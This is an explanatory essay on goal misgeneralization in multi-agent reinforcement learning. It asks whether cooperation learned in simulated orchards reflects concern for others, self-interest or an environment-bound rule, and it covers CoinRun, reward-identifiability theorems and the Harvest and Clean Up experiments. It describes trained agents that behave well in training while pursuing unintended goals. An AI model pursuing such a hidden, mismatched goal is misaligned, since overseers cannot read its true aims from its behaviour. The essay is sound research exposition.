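# Failed transfer of learned cooperation as a case of goal misgeneralization

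## Concern for others, or a rule that fits one environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several computer programs, called agents, in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Agents that learn side by side often end up cooperating, for example by leaving resources time to grow back, taking turns, or keeping out of each other's way. It is hard to tell whether they have learned something that would carry over to new partners and surroundings, or only a pattern that happens to work where they learned it.

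In a hypothetical case, two agents have trained together for millions of steps in a simulated orchard, each earning one point for every apple it picks. Apples grow in a left patch and a right patch. Either agent could walk over and strip the other's trees, but neither does. One picks on the left, its co-player (the other agent in the environment, whether partner or rival) picks on the right, and both score well. Then the left patch stops bearing fruit.

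What happens next depends on why the two agents had kept the peace. They might have *concern for others*, meaning a disposition to accept a worse outcome for oneself to improve another's, which keeps responding to the other's outcome when the environment changes. This definition does not require any feeling. With this disposition, the agent on the right would leave apples for its hungry neighbour, even though it had never needed to do so in the old orchard.

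The peace might instead have been *instrumental cooperation*, in which each agent pursues its own reward and cooperates because doing so earns it more. The agent on the left would then cross over as soon as crossing earned it more reward than staying. The agent on the right would share if it would lose more reward in a fight than it would gain from the apples, and otherwise keep everything.

The remaining possibility is an *environment-bound rule*, a learned rule such as "stay in the left patch" that produces cooperative outcomes only while certain features of the training environment hold. If apples grew only in the right patch, the agent on the left would still stay among its bare trees. An observer who counted only raids and fights would find none and record perfect cooperation, even though one of the two agents scored nothing.

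Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, describe the same difficulty in people. Someone may volunteer at a charity to help the community or to impress a date, and the work looks the same either way. If the date is sent to work elsewhere and the volunteer leaves at once, the volunteer was probably there for the date. But staying is harder to interpret, because research on animals shows that purposive actions stop when their reward loses its value, while habits continue. So an agent that keeps cooperating after it stops benefiting is probably not cooperating for the benefit, but it could still be acting out of habit.

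### What training changes

Training changes an agent's *policy*, which maps what the agent observes to the probability of choosing each action. In most of the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network. The *reward* is a number that the environment returns after each step. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe training as a loop in which the agent selects an action under its current policy, receives a reward, and updates the policy so that actions with a higher estimated value become more likely. The agent usually learns to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

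In independent learning, the simplest way to train two agents together, each agent treats its co-player as part of the environment, which keeps changing because the co-player is learning too. The agent doesn't need to represent its co-player as something that can do well or badly. In self-play, another common arrangement, an agent trains with copies of itself, as the Go program AlphaGo did for part of its training. Self-play supplies a partner of matching skill at every stage, but exposes the agent to a very narrow range of partners. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, warn that apparent progress in such training may come from agents that have become "increasingly overfit to one another's behavior", and they expect such overfitting to be brittle.

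### Dilemmas that unfold over time

In a social dilemma, each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all act selfishly than if all cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook example, each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) objected in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that real dilemmas take time and involve more than a single choice between two actions. They wrote, "Cooperativeness is a property that applies to policies, not elementary actions." Judging whether an agent in the orchard is cooperative or selfish therefore requires watching how it behaves over an episode, since a single step to the left is neither.

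Their definition carries the old payoffs over to policies. Let R be the long-run payoff to each player when both follow cooperative policies and P the payoff when both follow defecting ones. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. A *sequential social dilemma* is a game played over many steps in which

- R > P and R > S, so mutual cooperation beats both mutual defection and being exploited;
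- 2R > T + S, so steady cooperation beats an even mix of exploiting and being exploited;
- T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), so that there is some reason to defect.

*SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test environments, applies the analogous conditions to average rewards in larger groups. Full cooperation must yield a higher average reward than either full defection or being exploited by defectors.

Leibo and colleagues classify policies as cooperative or defecting by setting thresholds on a measurable behaviour. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth one point each, and the apples regrow after a delay. Each agent also has a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting earns no points, and the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself, so frequent use of the beam counts as defection and infrequent use as cooperation. The label is based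 on what a policy does in one game, so policies that work in quite different ways can get the same label.

After 40 million steps of training in Gathering, agents that had learned where apples were scarce, or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, used the beam often. Agents that had learned amid plenty used it less. Some of the peace in Gathering may come from agents that never learned to fight, rather than from a better disposition toward others. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents *more* aggressive in this game, and their explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is difficult to learn, while peaceful picking hardly depends on the rival. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Coordination is the difficult part there, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Leibo and colleagues claim to address only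 whatever part of cooperation arises "by habit".

Instrumental cooperation has a simpler theory. Geng and colleagues study a repeated game in which a cooperator gives up c so that its co-player gains b, with b larger than c. One policy that independent learners reach and keep is "win-stay, lose-shift": cooperate if both players made the same choice last round, and defect if their choices differed. Suppose both follow it and one of them defects once. The defector saves c in that round. In the next round both defect, because their choices differed, and the defector misses out on b − c. After that both cooperate again. With discount factor γ, defecting once lowers the defector's own total return if γ(b − c) > c, that is, if γ > c/(b − c). This condition does not include the co-player's welfare. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable for any discount factor above one half.

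But in both Gathering and Wolfpack, more patient agents, which gave more weight to future rewards, defected more readily. In Gathering, this is probably because removing a rival brings a benefit only later. Patience could favour peace in some environments and defection in others if it simply makes an agent better at serving its own long-run reward.

Cooperation in training does not necessarily mean that cooperating earns more reward than defecting. Geng and colleagues found that in a one-shot version of the game, where defecting is always the better choice, learners can still settle into mostly cooperating, provided they start with optimistic estimates and explore too rarely to correct them. More exploration removes the effect.

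### The coin at the end of the level

The concern that an agent may behave well in training for the wrong reasons is older than its application to cooperation, and its best-known example comes from a single-player game. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a wide variety of computer-generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents became good at the game. When the experimenters then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

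This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained with the right rewards still acts competently in new conditions but pursues an unintended goal. In a *capability failure*, by contrast, the agent can no longer act competently towards any goal, as when it falls into the first pit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes goal misgeneralization as drawing incorrect general lessons from training data, and uses the coin as its example. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives one reason to distinguish the two failures. Making an agent better at predicting its world should reduce capability failures, but if the agent plans towards the wrong goal, better predictions may only help it reach that goal.

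Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned to run to the right or to go to the wall where the coin usually is. The training levels could not distinguish these explanations, because the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were all in the same place. The researchers therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent continued through it and further right. An environment built so that rival explanations predict different behaviour is called a *probe environment*.

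A success rate would have been a poor guide here too. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps got the coin in 55.50%, because the coin often lay on the way. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at staying alive, and recordings showed it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

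Langosco and colleagues (2022) found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made agents much better at pursuing the coin itself, and more randomization helped further. Later work suggests that the share needed varies between environments. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried a range of proportions in three maze games. In one game, it was enough for about 1% of levels to separate the true goal from its stand-in. In the other two, standard training went wrong until the share reached about 10%. Methods that seek out levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score usually did better, though not always.

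*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which goal an agent will acquire. Agents from over 100 training histories were put into more than 250 new mazes, each containing two objects. Giving each object a single score predicted the preferred one in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences followed the features that stood out most to the network, with shape usually counting for more than colour. These single-agent mazes cannot establish whether the same is true in shared environments. If it is, there is some reason for pessimism about the orchard, because the left side of a map is conspicuous, while how well a neighbour is doing may not be visible at all.

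The analogy with CoinRun is limited. CoinRun's reward represented exactly what the designers wanted, but in the orchard each agent earned points only for its own apples. An agent that lets its neighbour starve may therefore be doing just what it was trained to do, and self-interest would then be a better name for the failure. The case for goal misgeneralization is stronger when designers use an *other-regarding reward*, which includes a term for what co-players receive, and the agent still learns "stay on the left".

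### Testing the agent or testing the method

There are two ways to find out what happens when the left patch fails. *Frozen transfer* tests the trained policy by placing it in the new orchard, or with new co-players, without further training. *Retraining* tests the training method by starting a new policy in the new orchard with the same algorithm and reward. If retrained agents learn to share the right-hand patch, the result supports the training method but is no evidence about the original pair, which might still stay at the bare left patch.

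Testing a frozen agent and retraining a new one can give opposite results. A frozen agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift cooperates only when both players made the same choice in the previous round. If it starts from mutual cooperation with a co-player that always cooperates, their choices match in every round, so it cooperates forever. Defecting would earn it more each time because this co-player never retaliates, and a new agent trained against the same co-player should learn to defect. Training had produced cooperation because cooperation earned more reward, but the agent learned a rule about matching choices, which only frozen transfer reveals.

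Leibo and colleagues found that scarcity breeds aggression in Gathering by training separate agents at each level of abundance, so the finding does not show that peaceful agents turn on each other when apples run short. To estimate payoffs, they also matched finished policies from the plentiful and scarce settings against each other, which is close to testing frozen policies in new conditions. The peaceful policy did badly against an aggressive one because, they explain, it does not try to tag its rival. An agent that stays peaceful even when this lowers its own reward might seem to be concerned for others, but a policy that had never learned to tag would behave in the same way.

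Once an agent has stopped learning, researchers can test it in a new physical environment, as in CoinRun, or with new co-players. Agapiou and colleagues built Melting Pot for the second kind of test. Agents train freely in a given physical environment and are then tested there with co-players they have never encountered.

"Frozen" means that the network's weights are fixed, but the agent's behaviour can still change. The agents that Mao and colleagues tested have a memory, so they can adjust within an episode to costs they never met in training, and this ability is part of what they learned. It also matters whether the co-players are still learning. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) froze one agent and let its co-player continue learning, and the co-player came to cooperate where it would otherwise have defected. A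 rise in joint cooperation under those conditions reflects the co-player's learning as much as the frozen agent's disposition. A little extra training in the new environment is not a clean compromise between the two tests. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal, so an agent tested after extra training shows a mixture of earlier and newly learned behaviour.

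## Why cooperation in one environment fits several goals

Watching an agent for longer in its training environment does not necessarily reveal its goal. If two goals call for the same behaviour there, another million steps of that behaviour will fit both. The example below shows how this happens in the two-patch orchard, using invented numbers for the outcomes.

### The orchard in numbers

Suppose that the agent under test picks in the left patch and its co-player picks in the right one. Let the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, be

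U = own reward + w × co-player's reward.

The weight w is the value the agent places on one point for its co-player, measured in its own points. With w = 0, the agent pursues only its own reward, so any cooperation is instrumental. With w = 0.8, it also cares about the co-player's reward and would, for example, give up one point to get the co-player two.

In training, the agent can stay in the left patch or cross to the right. Staying earns the agent and its co-player 5 points each. Crossing takes time and gets in the co-player's way, so it earns the agent 4 points and the co-player 3. If the agent gives the co-player's reward a weight of w, staying has a utility of 5 + 5w and crossing has a utility of 4 + 3w. The difference is 1 + 2w, so staying is best whenever w is above −0.5, even for a mildly spiteful agent whose w is negative. An agent that has no utility function and just follows the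 rule "stay left" also stays.

Two probe environments distinguish these explanations. In the first, the co-player's patch is bare. The agent can keep all the fruit on the left, for payoffs of (5, 0), or cede some of it, for payoffs of (3, 4). If the co-player cannot retaliate, these payoffs are complete, and ceding is better only if 3 + 4w > 5, or w > 0.5. The rule-follower picks as usual and keeps everything.

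In the second probe, the co-player is absent, and the right patch offers 9 points while the left offers 5. Nobody else's reward is at stake, so any agent that seeks reward crosses to the right, whatever its value of w, but the rule-follower stays on the left.

| Explanation | Training | Co-player's patch is bare | Co-player is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | stays (5 against 4) | keeps all (5 against 3) | crosses (9 against 5) |
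| w = 0.8 | stays (9 against 6.4) | cedes some (6.2 against 5) | crosses (9 against 5) |
| Rule "stay left" | stays | keeps all | stays |

Neither probe alone is enough to identify the agent's goal. An agent that withholds all the fruit from a hungry neighbour could be self-interested or following the rule. If it instead crosses when its neighbour is away, it is not following the rule, but w could have any value.

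Even both together leave w imprecise. An agent with w = 0.3 behaves just like one with w = 0, because the bare-patch probe only tests whether w is above 0.5. More generally, an agent will give up c points so that its co-player gains b if w is above c/b, and an experimenter can vary that ratio. An agent with w = 0.8 gives up the points when the ratio is 0.5 or 0.75 but refuses at 0.875. These three probes place w between 0.75 and 0.875, and each further probe can halve the interval.

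A more elaborate rule could still produce the same behaviour as concern. "Stay left, but leave some fruit if the neighbour's patch is bare, and go where the fruit is if the neighbour is away" passes both probes just as w = 0.8 does. But this rule needs an exception for each probe, whereas w = 0.8 explains both and also predicts behaviour in the next one. That is evidence for concern, though how strong is a separate question, and a neural network need not learn the rule that is shortest to write down.

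### How much one environment leaves open

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers usually assume the demonstrator is human, but the mathematics applies equally to a trained agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons why behaviour in one fixed environment cannot determine the reward function.

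One reason is harmless. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, changes no decision. (A completely flat reward also fits any behaviour, since it makes every action equally good.) Amin and Singh call this *representational* unidentifiability. The troublesome kind is *experimental* unidentifiability, where two rewards lead to the same choices in this environment but would lead to different ones elsewhere.

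In their example, an agent in a grid of squares always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, carries a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever that does not lengthen the trip. The agent's path would be the same in both cases. Moving the walls reveals that y matters, and in a further layout the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. The neighbour's welfare in the orchard is like y because, in training, the agent serves it on the way to its own reward.

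*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how much of the reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. In an environment with 100 states (a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment) and four actions in each, the reward function consists of 400 numbers, one for each action in each state. The policy gives four probabilities per state, but they must add up to one, so a complete record of behaviour supplies only 300 independent numbers. This leaves 100 numbers undetermined, one per state.

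Cao and colleagues proved that an observer may fill in these missing numbers however they like. The numbers correspond to the *value function* v(s), which is the total future return the agent expects from state s. For any policy π and any choice of v, exactly one reward function makes π optimal with those values:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E[v(s′)] is the average value of the state that follows action a. The result is about agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices varied, with λ setting the size of the bonus. Such an agent gives every action some probability, and better actions more, so its choice frequencies carry information about how strongly it prefers one action to another. Even with this extra information, the reward stays open.

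Several goals can fit the same behaviour because behaviour depends on both immediate reward and what the agent expects to follow. An agent might head for the left patch because being there is rewarding in itself, or because apples will follow. Adding a reward for entering the patch and a matching penalty for leaving it does not change the agent's behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour alone identifies the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", which is an adjustment of this kind.

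*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second source of freedom that matters more for cooperation. With the starting conditions and dynamics fixed, the reward is also undetermined in states the agent never visits. The neighbour never goes hungry in the training orchard, so any reward for feeding a hungry neighbour, whether large, zero or negative, is consistent with everything the agent has done.

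### What a second environment adds

Changing the environment removes much of this freedom. Amin and Singh considered an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere and who sees the agent's full policy each time. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state. To compare two states, the experimenter lets the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. One environment can hold many such comparisons, so each experiment halves the list of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent, as with the narrowing of w above.

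The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the error the experimenter will tolerate. For a thousand states and an error of one thousandth of the range of rewards, about 30 would be enough. Nobody can rearrange a real environment so freely, so Amin and Singh also studied an experimenter who can only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid where the largest reward was 10. Even with the agent's entire policy known, their best estimate from any single layout was off by more than 5 for at least one square. For experimenters with a limited set of environments, they proved that repeatedly picking the one expected to rule out the most candidate rewards comes close to the best possible strategy.

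Whether an observer can identify an agent's goal depends on the environments in which it sees the agent act. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), an observer faces a series of tasks that someone else may have chosen. In that case, the observer isn't guaranteed to identify the reward, because the same task might keep recurring. It can still do well by copying what the demonstrator did before. An observer can therefore predict an agent correctly for a long time in familiar orchards while being quite wrong about its goal, and the mistake will show only in an unfamiliar orchard.

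Cao and colleagues showed that two environments can be enough to identify the reward. The agents must have the same reward function and act optimally in the sense described above. The environments must share their states and actions but differ in their dynamics (where actions lead) or in the discount factor. They must also differ enough for the value functions to be disentangled, a condition the paper calls *value-distinguishing*. The reward consistent with both policies then "either does not exist, or is identified up to addition of a constant". This works because the adjustment that makes a different reward fit the same policy depends on where actions lead, so an adjustment that works in the first environment generally fails in the second.

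Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to check this condition by computer. Each environment has an unknown value for every state, so two environments with |S| states have 2|S| unknowns. Because both policies come from one reward, each action in each state gives an equation linking these unknowns. The observer puts the equations' coefficients in a matrix and computes its *rank*, the number of independent equations. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, one less than the number of unknowns because no behaviour could reveal the constant. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states, the rank was always the required 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent slipped also met the condition.

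The test fails for some ordinary environments. If part of the state changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, no number of environments will identify the reward. Weather in the orchard would be an example. An agent's reward might be much higher when it rains, but the agent can't affect the rain, so its behaviour will never show this.

Rolland and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. One is to restrict the possible rewards. In their model of a company's investments, which had 400 states, an unrestricted reward could not be identified, because the rank was 552 and needed to be 799. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, they could recover the weights exactly. The formula "own reward plus w times the co-player's reward" is a restriction of this kind, which is why so few probes were enough to narrow down w in the orchard.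 But the restriction also excludes "stay left", unless one adds the agent's position to the list of things it might value.

The other way is to predict only how the agent will behave in a particular third environment. This does not require knowing the full reward, provided that watching the agent there would not narrow the candidate rewards any further. In a grid where wind blows the agent about, observing optimal agents under four wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under a new one, although the reward remained unidentified. In the orchard, evidence from mild variations may support predictions about other mild variations yet be useless for predicting what happens when the neighbour's trees fail.

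Environments also differ in how informative they are. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grids that have the same kinds of square in different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid also works in the second. Learning only in the second grid leaves several rewards possible, and some of them produce the wrong behaviour in the first. The training orchard resembles the less informative grid, because staying left serves everyone there.

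### Why a new partner counts as a new environment

These theorems are about a single agent in an environment, while cooperation needs at least two. The step between them is short if the co-player's policy is fixed. Suppose that the co-player chooses action b in state s with probability π₂(b|s), and that P(s′|s, a, b) is the probability of reaching state s′ when the agent chooses a. From the agent's side, the chance of moving from s to s′ after action a is

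T(s′|s, a) = Σ_b π₂(b|s) P(s′|s, a, b),

an average over what the co-player might do. The co-player has become part of the dynamics, like the wind or the regrowth of apples, and the game has become a single-agent decision problem. A different partner means a different π₂ and therefore, as a rule, a different T. So a new partner in the old orchard can do the same work as a new orchard.

The co-player must not learn during the test, because T would then change over time. If it has a memory, the state must include the contents of that memory. The agent's reward function must also stay the same when the co-player changes, which is easiest to ensure if the state records how many apples each player has picked.

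Melting Pot, the test suite described earlier, uses this idea. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) summarizes the design as "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario", where the substrate is the physical part of the world and the background population is the set of unfamiliar co-players.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, examined what a single partner can reveal. A leader commits to a policy, and a follower with unknown rewards then chooses a nearly optimal response. If the leader never changes its policy, the follower's choices depend only on its rewards averaged over that policy. They proved that in some games, a leader that keeps to one policy while observing the follower cannot guarantee itself a near-optimal policy afterward, whichever policy it keeps to and however many responses it sees.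 A leader that varies its policy does better, and its shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of interactions. They compare varying the policy to the changed dynamics used by Rolland and colleagues. Their proofs cover games with one simultaneous choice per round, and they leave games that unfold over many states as an open problem.

If the partner in the orchard always keeps to the right-hand patch, we never see how the agent treats one that arrives late or takes too much. Replacing it with another agent that also keeps to the right hardly changes T, so the new partner is effectively the same as the old one. A different co-player helps if its behaviour would lead a self-interested agent and one concerned for its partner to act differently.

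### Agents that do not optimize afresh

All these identification results assume that the agent optimizes the same reward afresh in each environment. This fits trained agents badly, because the original agent's frozen policy does not optimize anything afresh. Retraining comes close to meeting the assumption, since a new policy learns to suit each new orchard. But if retraining works perfectly, an observer recovers the training reward, which the designers wrote themselves.

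One can see what goes wrong by applying the theorems of Cao and colleagues to a frozen agent anyway. Suppose that two orchards have the same states but different dynamics, and that the agent has no memory. Its policy π is then identical in both. If the pair of orchards is value-distinguishing, putting the same policy into both sets of equations forces the value function to be constant in at least one of them, and the formula for the reward shrinks to

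f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + constant.

This reward is highest for whatever the agent is most likely to do, so an agent that follows the rule "stay left" appears to value staying left. The solution to the equations only restates the rule as a goal, but because a solution exists, the observer has no sign that the assumption has failed.

The same applies to a frozen agent with concern for others. Its policy is also a fixed mapping from states to actions, so it cannot respond to a change it cannot detect. The probes in the orchard therefore work only if the agent can see the bare trees and the missing neighbour, or has a memory that lets it discover them during the episode. The probes then put the agent into states it never reached in training, and its behaviour in training doesn't show how it will act in them.

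Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is even harder when the observer does not know how rational the agent is. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The agent that stays left when nine points are available on the right might have a planner that ignores rewards and always stays left. It might be competently pursuing a reward for being on the left. Or it might seek the lowest reward and have a reward function that penalises staying left. These three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every environment, so further probes cannot separate them. A more ordinary possibility is that the agent is pursuing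 the nine points but cannot find its way across, which an experimenter can test for.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any description of an agent as a planner with a reward already specifies its policy, so a description of that policy as a rule needs to be barely longer. They call parts of this argument only semi-formal, and it depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define. Still, it weakens the earlier objection to elaborate rules, because the imitator's rule need not list exceptions. It could be "do what an agent with w = 0.8 would do", which is hardly longer than w = 0.8 itself.

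That ambiguity is harmless here, because an agent that followed this rule everywhere would meet the definition of concern for others. The problem is a rule that matches w = 0.8 in every orchard tried so far but differs from it in the next. To exclude such a rule, an experimenter has to assume something about how the agent turns goals into actions, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the experimenter cannot get this assumption from observation alone.

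## How learners come to cooperate through territory and turn-taking

We cannot tell what an agent is pursuing from its behaviour alone, but knowing how it learned makes some explanations more likely. Much of the evidence comes from three simulated worlds, Gathering, Harvest and Clean Up, which researchers introduced in 2017 and 2018. In each, agents that learn by collecting apples can come to behave in ways that look considerate, such as leaving a rival alone, keeping to one area or taking turns at a chore.

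### Peace amid plenty

In Gathering, the agents that Leibo and colleagues trained used the beam more when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. Where apples regrew faster than one agent could pick them, removing a rival brought no extra apples, so even patient agents did not learn to attack.

Whether agents adopted a behaviour depended on how easily they could learn it as well as how much reward it earned. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, probably because extra experience improves dodging more than aiming. Differences in beam use between environments appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When beam use changed later, it nearly always rose, so an experimenter who stops training early may see fewer attacks than one who continues.

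Aggression can produce behavior that resembles turn-taking. When two aggressive agents meet in Gathering, they keep knocking each other out, and each has the apples to itself while the other is away. A record of who picked apples and when would show the two agents alternating.

### Territory in Harvest

Apples in Gathering always grow back. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied a game in which they can run out, which later work calls Harvest. The chance that an apple appears on an empty spot at each step depends on how many apples stand within two squares of it:

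- with no apples nearby, the chance is zero;
- with one or two, it is 1%;
- with three or four, it is 5%;
- with more than four, it is 10%.

A gap in a full patch therefore refills after about 10 steps on average, while a gap beside one or two apples takes about 100. A patch picked bare stays bare until the world resets at the end of the 1,000-step episode.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, but sharing a patch with other agents weakens the incentive to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that sparing one apple now leads to six more later. An agent on its own gives up one apple and gets six. If twelve agents share the later apples equally, the agent that spared the apple can expect only half an apple back, so it does better to eat it. The lone agent spares apples purely for its own benefit, but an observer who sees only the restraint might think it was being considerate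 of others.

When several agents learned together on an open map, their behaviour went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, they wandered, picked the apples they found and learned not to use the beam, which had no benefit for them at that point. Then they became efficient at picking apples and stripped the map. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random, and they took the last apple about 500 steps into the episode. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level.

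The recovery came from agents tagging their rivals, which removes them for 25 steps and leaves more apples for the tagger. Agents learned to do this even when apples were fairly plentiful. Because some agents were always out of the game, fewer were picking and the apples had time to regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode.

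This makes it hard to measure cooperation by its results. Perolat and colleagues measured sustainability by the average time at which agents collected their apples, so agents scored well if their harvest lasted the whole episode. They measured peace separately, by how much time agents spent untagged. Over the recovery, sustainability rose while peace fell. An experimenter who recorded only sustainability would have concluded that the agents had learned restraint.

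Territory appeared most clearly when only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvest there at a rate the trees could sustain. It ranged over less ground than the others and collected more apples. The other eleven generally stripped the rest of the map. The agent's patch stayed healthy because, as with the lone agent, nobody else could take the apples it left unpicked.

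When all agents had the beam, walls made it possible for them to hold territories. Perolat and colleagues built maps with the same arrangement of apples in four regions and varied how easily agents could keep others out. On one map, each region had a single entrance. Another map had two more entrances to each region, and a third had no interior walls. Rewards were less equal when it was easier to exclude others, because the first agent to learn to defend a region could take most of the apples. On the ordinary single-entrance map, this early lead faded as the others learned. On a version where one region's apples regrew faster because they were closer together, the others never caught up.

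Holding a territory is therefore an effective way to preserve a resource, and in these experiments it worked by shutting other agents out. Each agent earned reward only for its own apples, and self-interest is enough to explain the results. However, they do not show whether a trained agent would give up its territory if holding it no longer increased its reward.

### Turn-taking in Clean Up

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) used two games, Harvest and Clean Up. Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which private gain tempts each agent to deplete a shared resource. Clean Up is a public goods dilemma, in which each agent must give something up to provide a benefit for all. Five agents pick apples in an orchard whose growth depends on a river some distance away. Pollution builds up in the river, and an agent that goes to clear it cannot pick apples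 in the meantime.

If F is the polluted fraction of the river, then in the version that McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) used in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, the chance of an apple regrowing at each step is

0.03 × (0.32 − F) / 0.32.

The growth rate is 3% when the river is clean, 1.5% when 16% of it is polluted, and zero once 32% is polluted. New pollution appears on about every second step, so a single cleaning helps only briefly.

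Learners that seek only their own apples usually fail at this game. McKee and colleagues added a motive for good reputation. Let c be an agent's recent cleaning, which rises by one with each step spent cleaning and otherwise fades by 3% per step, and let c̄ be the group's average. Besides its apples, the agent received

−α max(c̄ − c, 0) − β max(c − c̄, 0),

with α around 2.7 and β around 0.18. Falling one unit below the average thus cost about 15 times as much as rising one unit above it. Strictly, this is not an other-regarding reward, because it has no term for what co-players receive. It compares amounts of cleaning, and an agent could satisfy it by scrubbing a river that fed nobody's orchard.

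McKee and colleagues trained 120 agents in an *identifiable* condition, where each could see how much every member of its group had cleaned, and another 120 in an *anonymous* condition, where each could see this only for nearby members. Each agent learned from 100 million steps, in groups of five drawn at random for every episode. They then stopped the learning and observed 24 groups from each population for seven episodes each. They also had 120 people play in groups of five, with each group playing seven episodes in each condition.

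| | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's points | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Territoriality score | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The agents' points can't be compared with people's, because they played versions of the game that differed in length and growth rates. Within each version, the groups whose members could track one another cleaned more, earned more, took turns more and divided the river into territories less. Dividing the river might also have worked, since McKee and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with other motives solved Clean Up partly through spatial arrangements.

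The turn-taking score is based on how many entries into the river other members make between one member's consecutive entries. An immediate return scores 0, four or more intervening entries score 1, and the episode's score is the average. If each of five members were equally likely to make every entry, the score would be about 0.59. Agents in the identifiable condition scored clearly above this random baseline, but people, at 0.62, barely exceeded it. The comparison is rough, since a group in which some members seldom clean would score lower by chance, but the human figures are weak evidence of anything like a rota.

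The fall in territoriality is also weaker evidence than it looks. The score is essentially one divided by the number of members who visited the average square of the river, so 0.58 corresponds to about 1.7 visitors per square and 0.42 to about 2.4. When groups spend more time cleaning, their members will tend to visit more of the same squares, however they coordinate.

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, reinterpreted the same experiment. Their claim that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong, since cleaning fell by 29% among agents and 15% among people. Their explanation of why turn-taking prevailed is more useful. An agent in the orchard can see a cleaner leave the river, and apples soon become scarce unless another agent takes over the cleaning. The departure is therefore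 a reliable cue to start cleaning.

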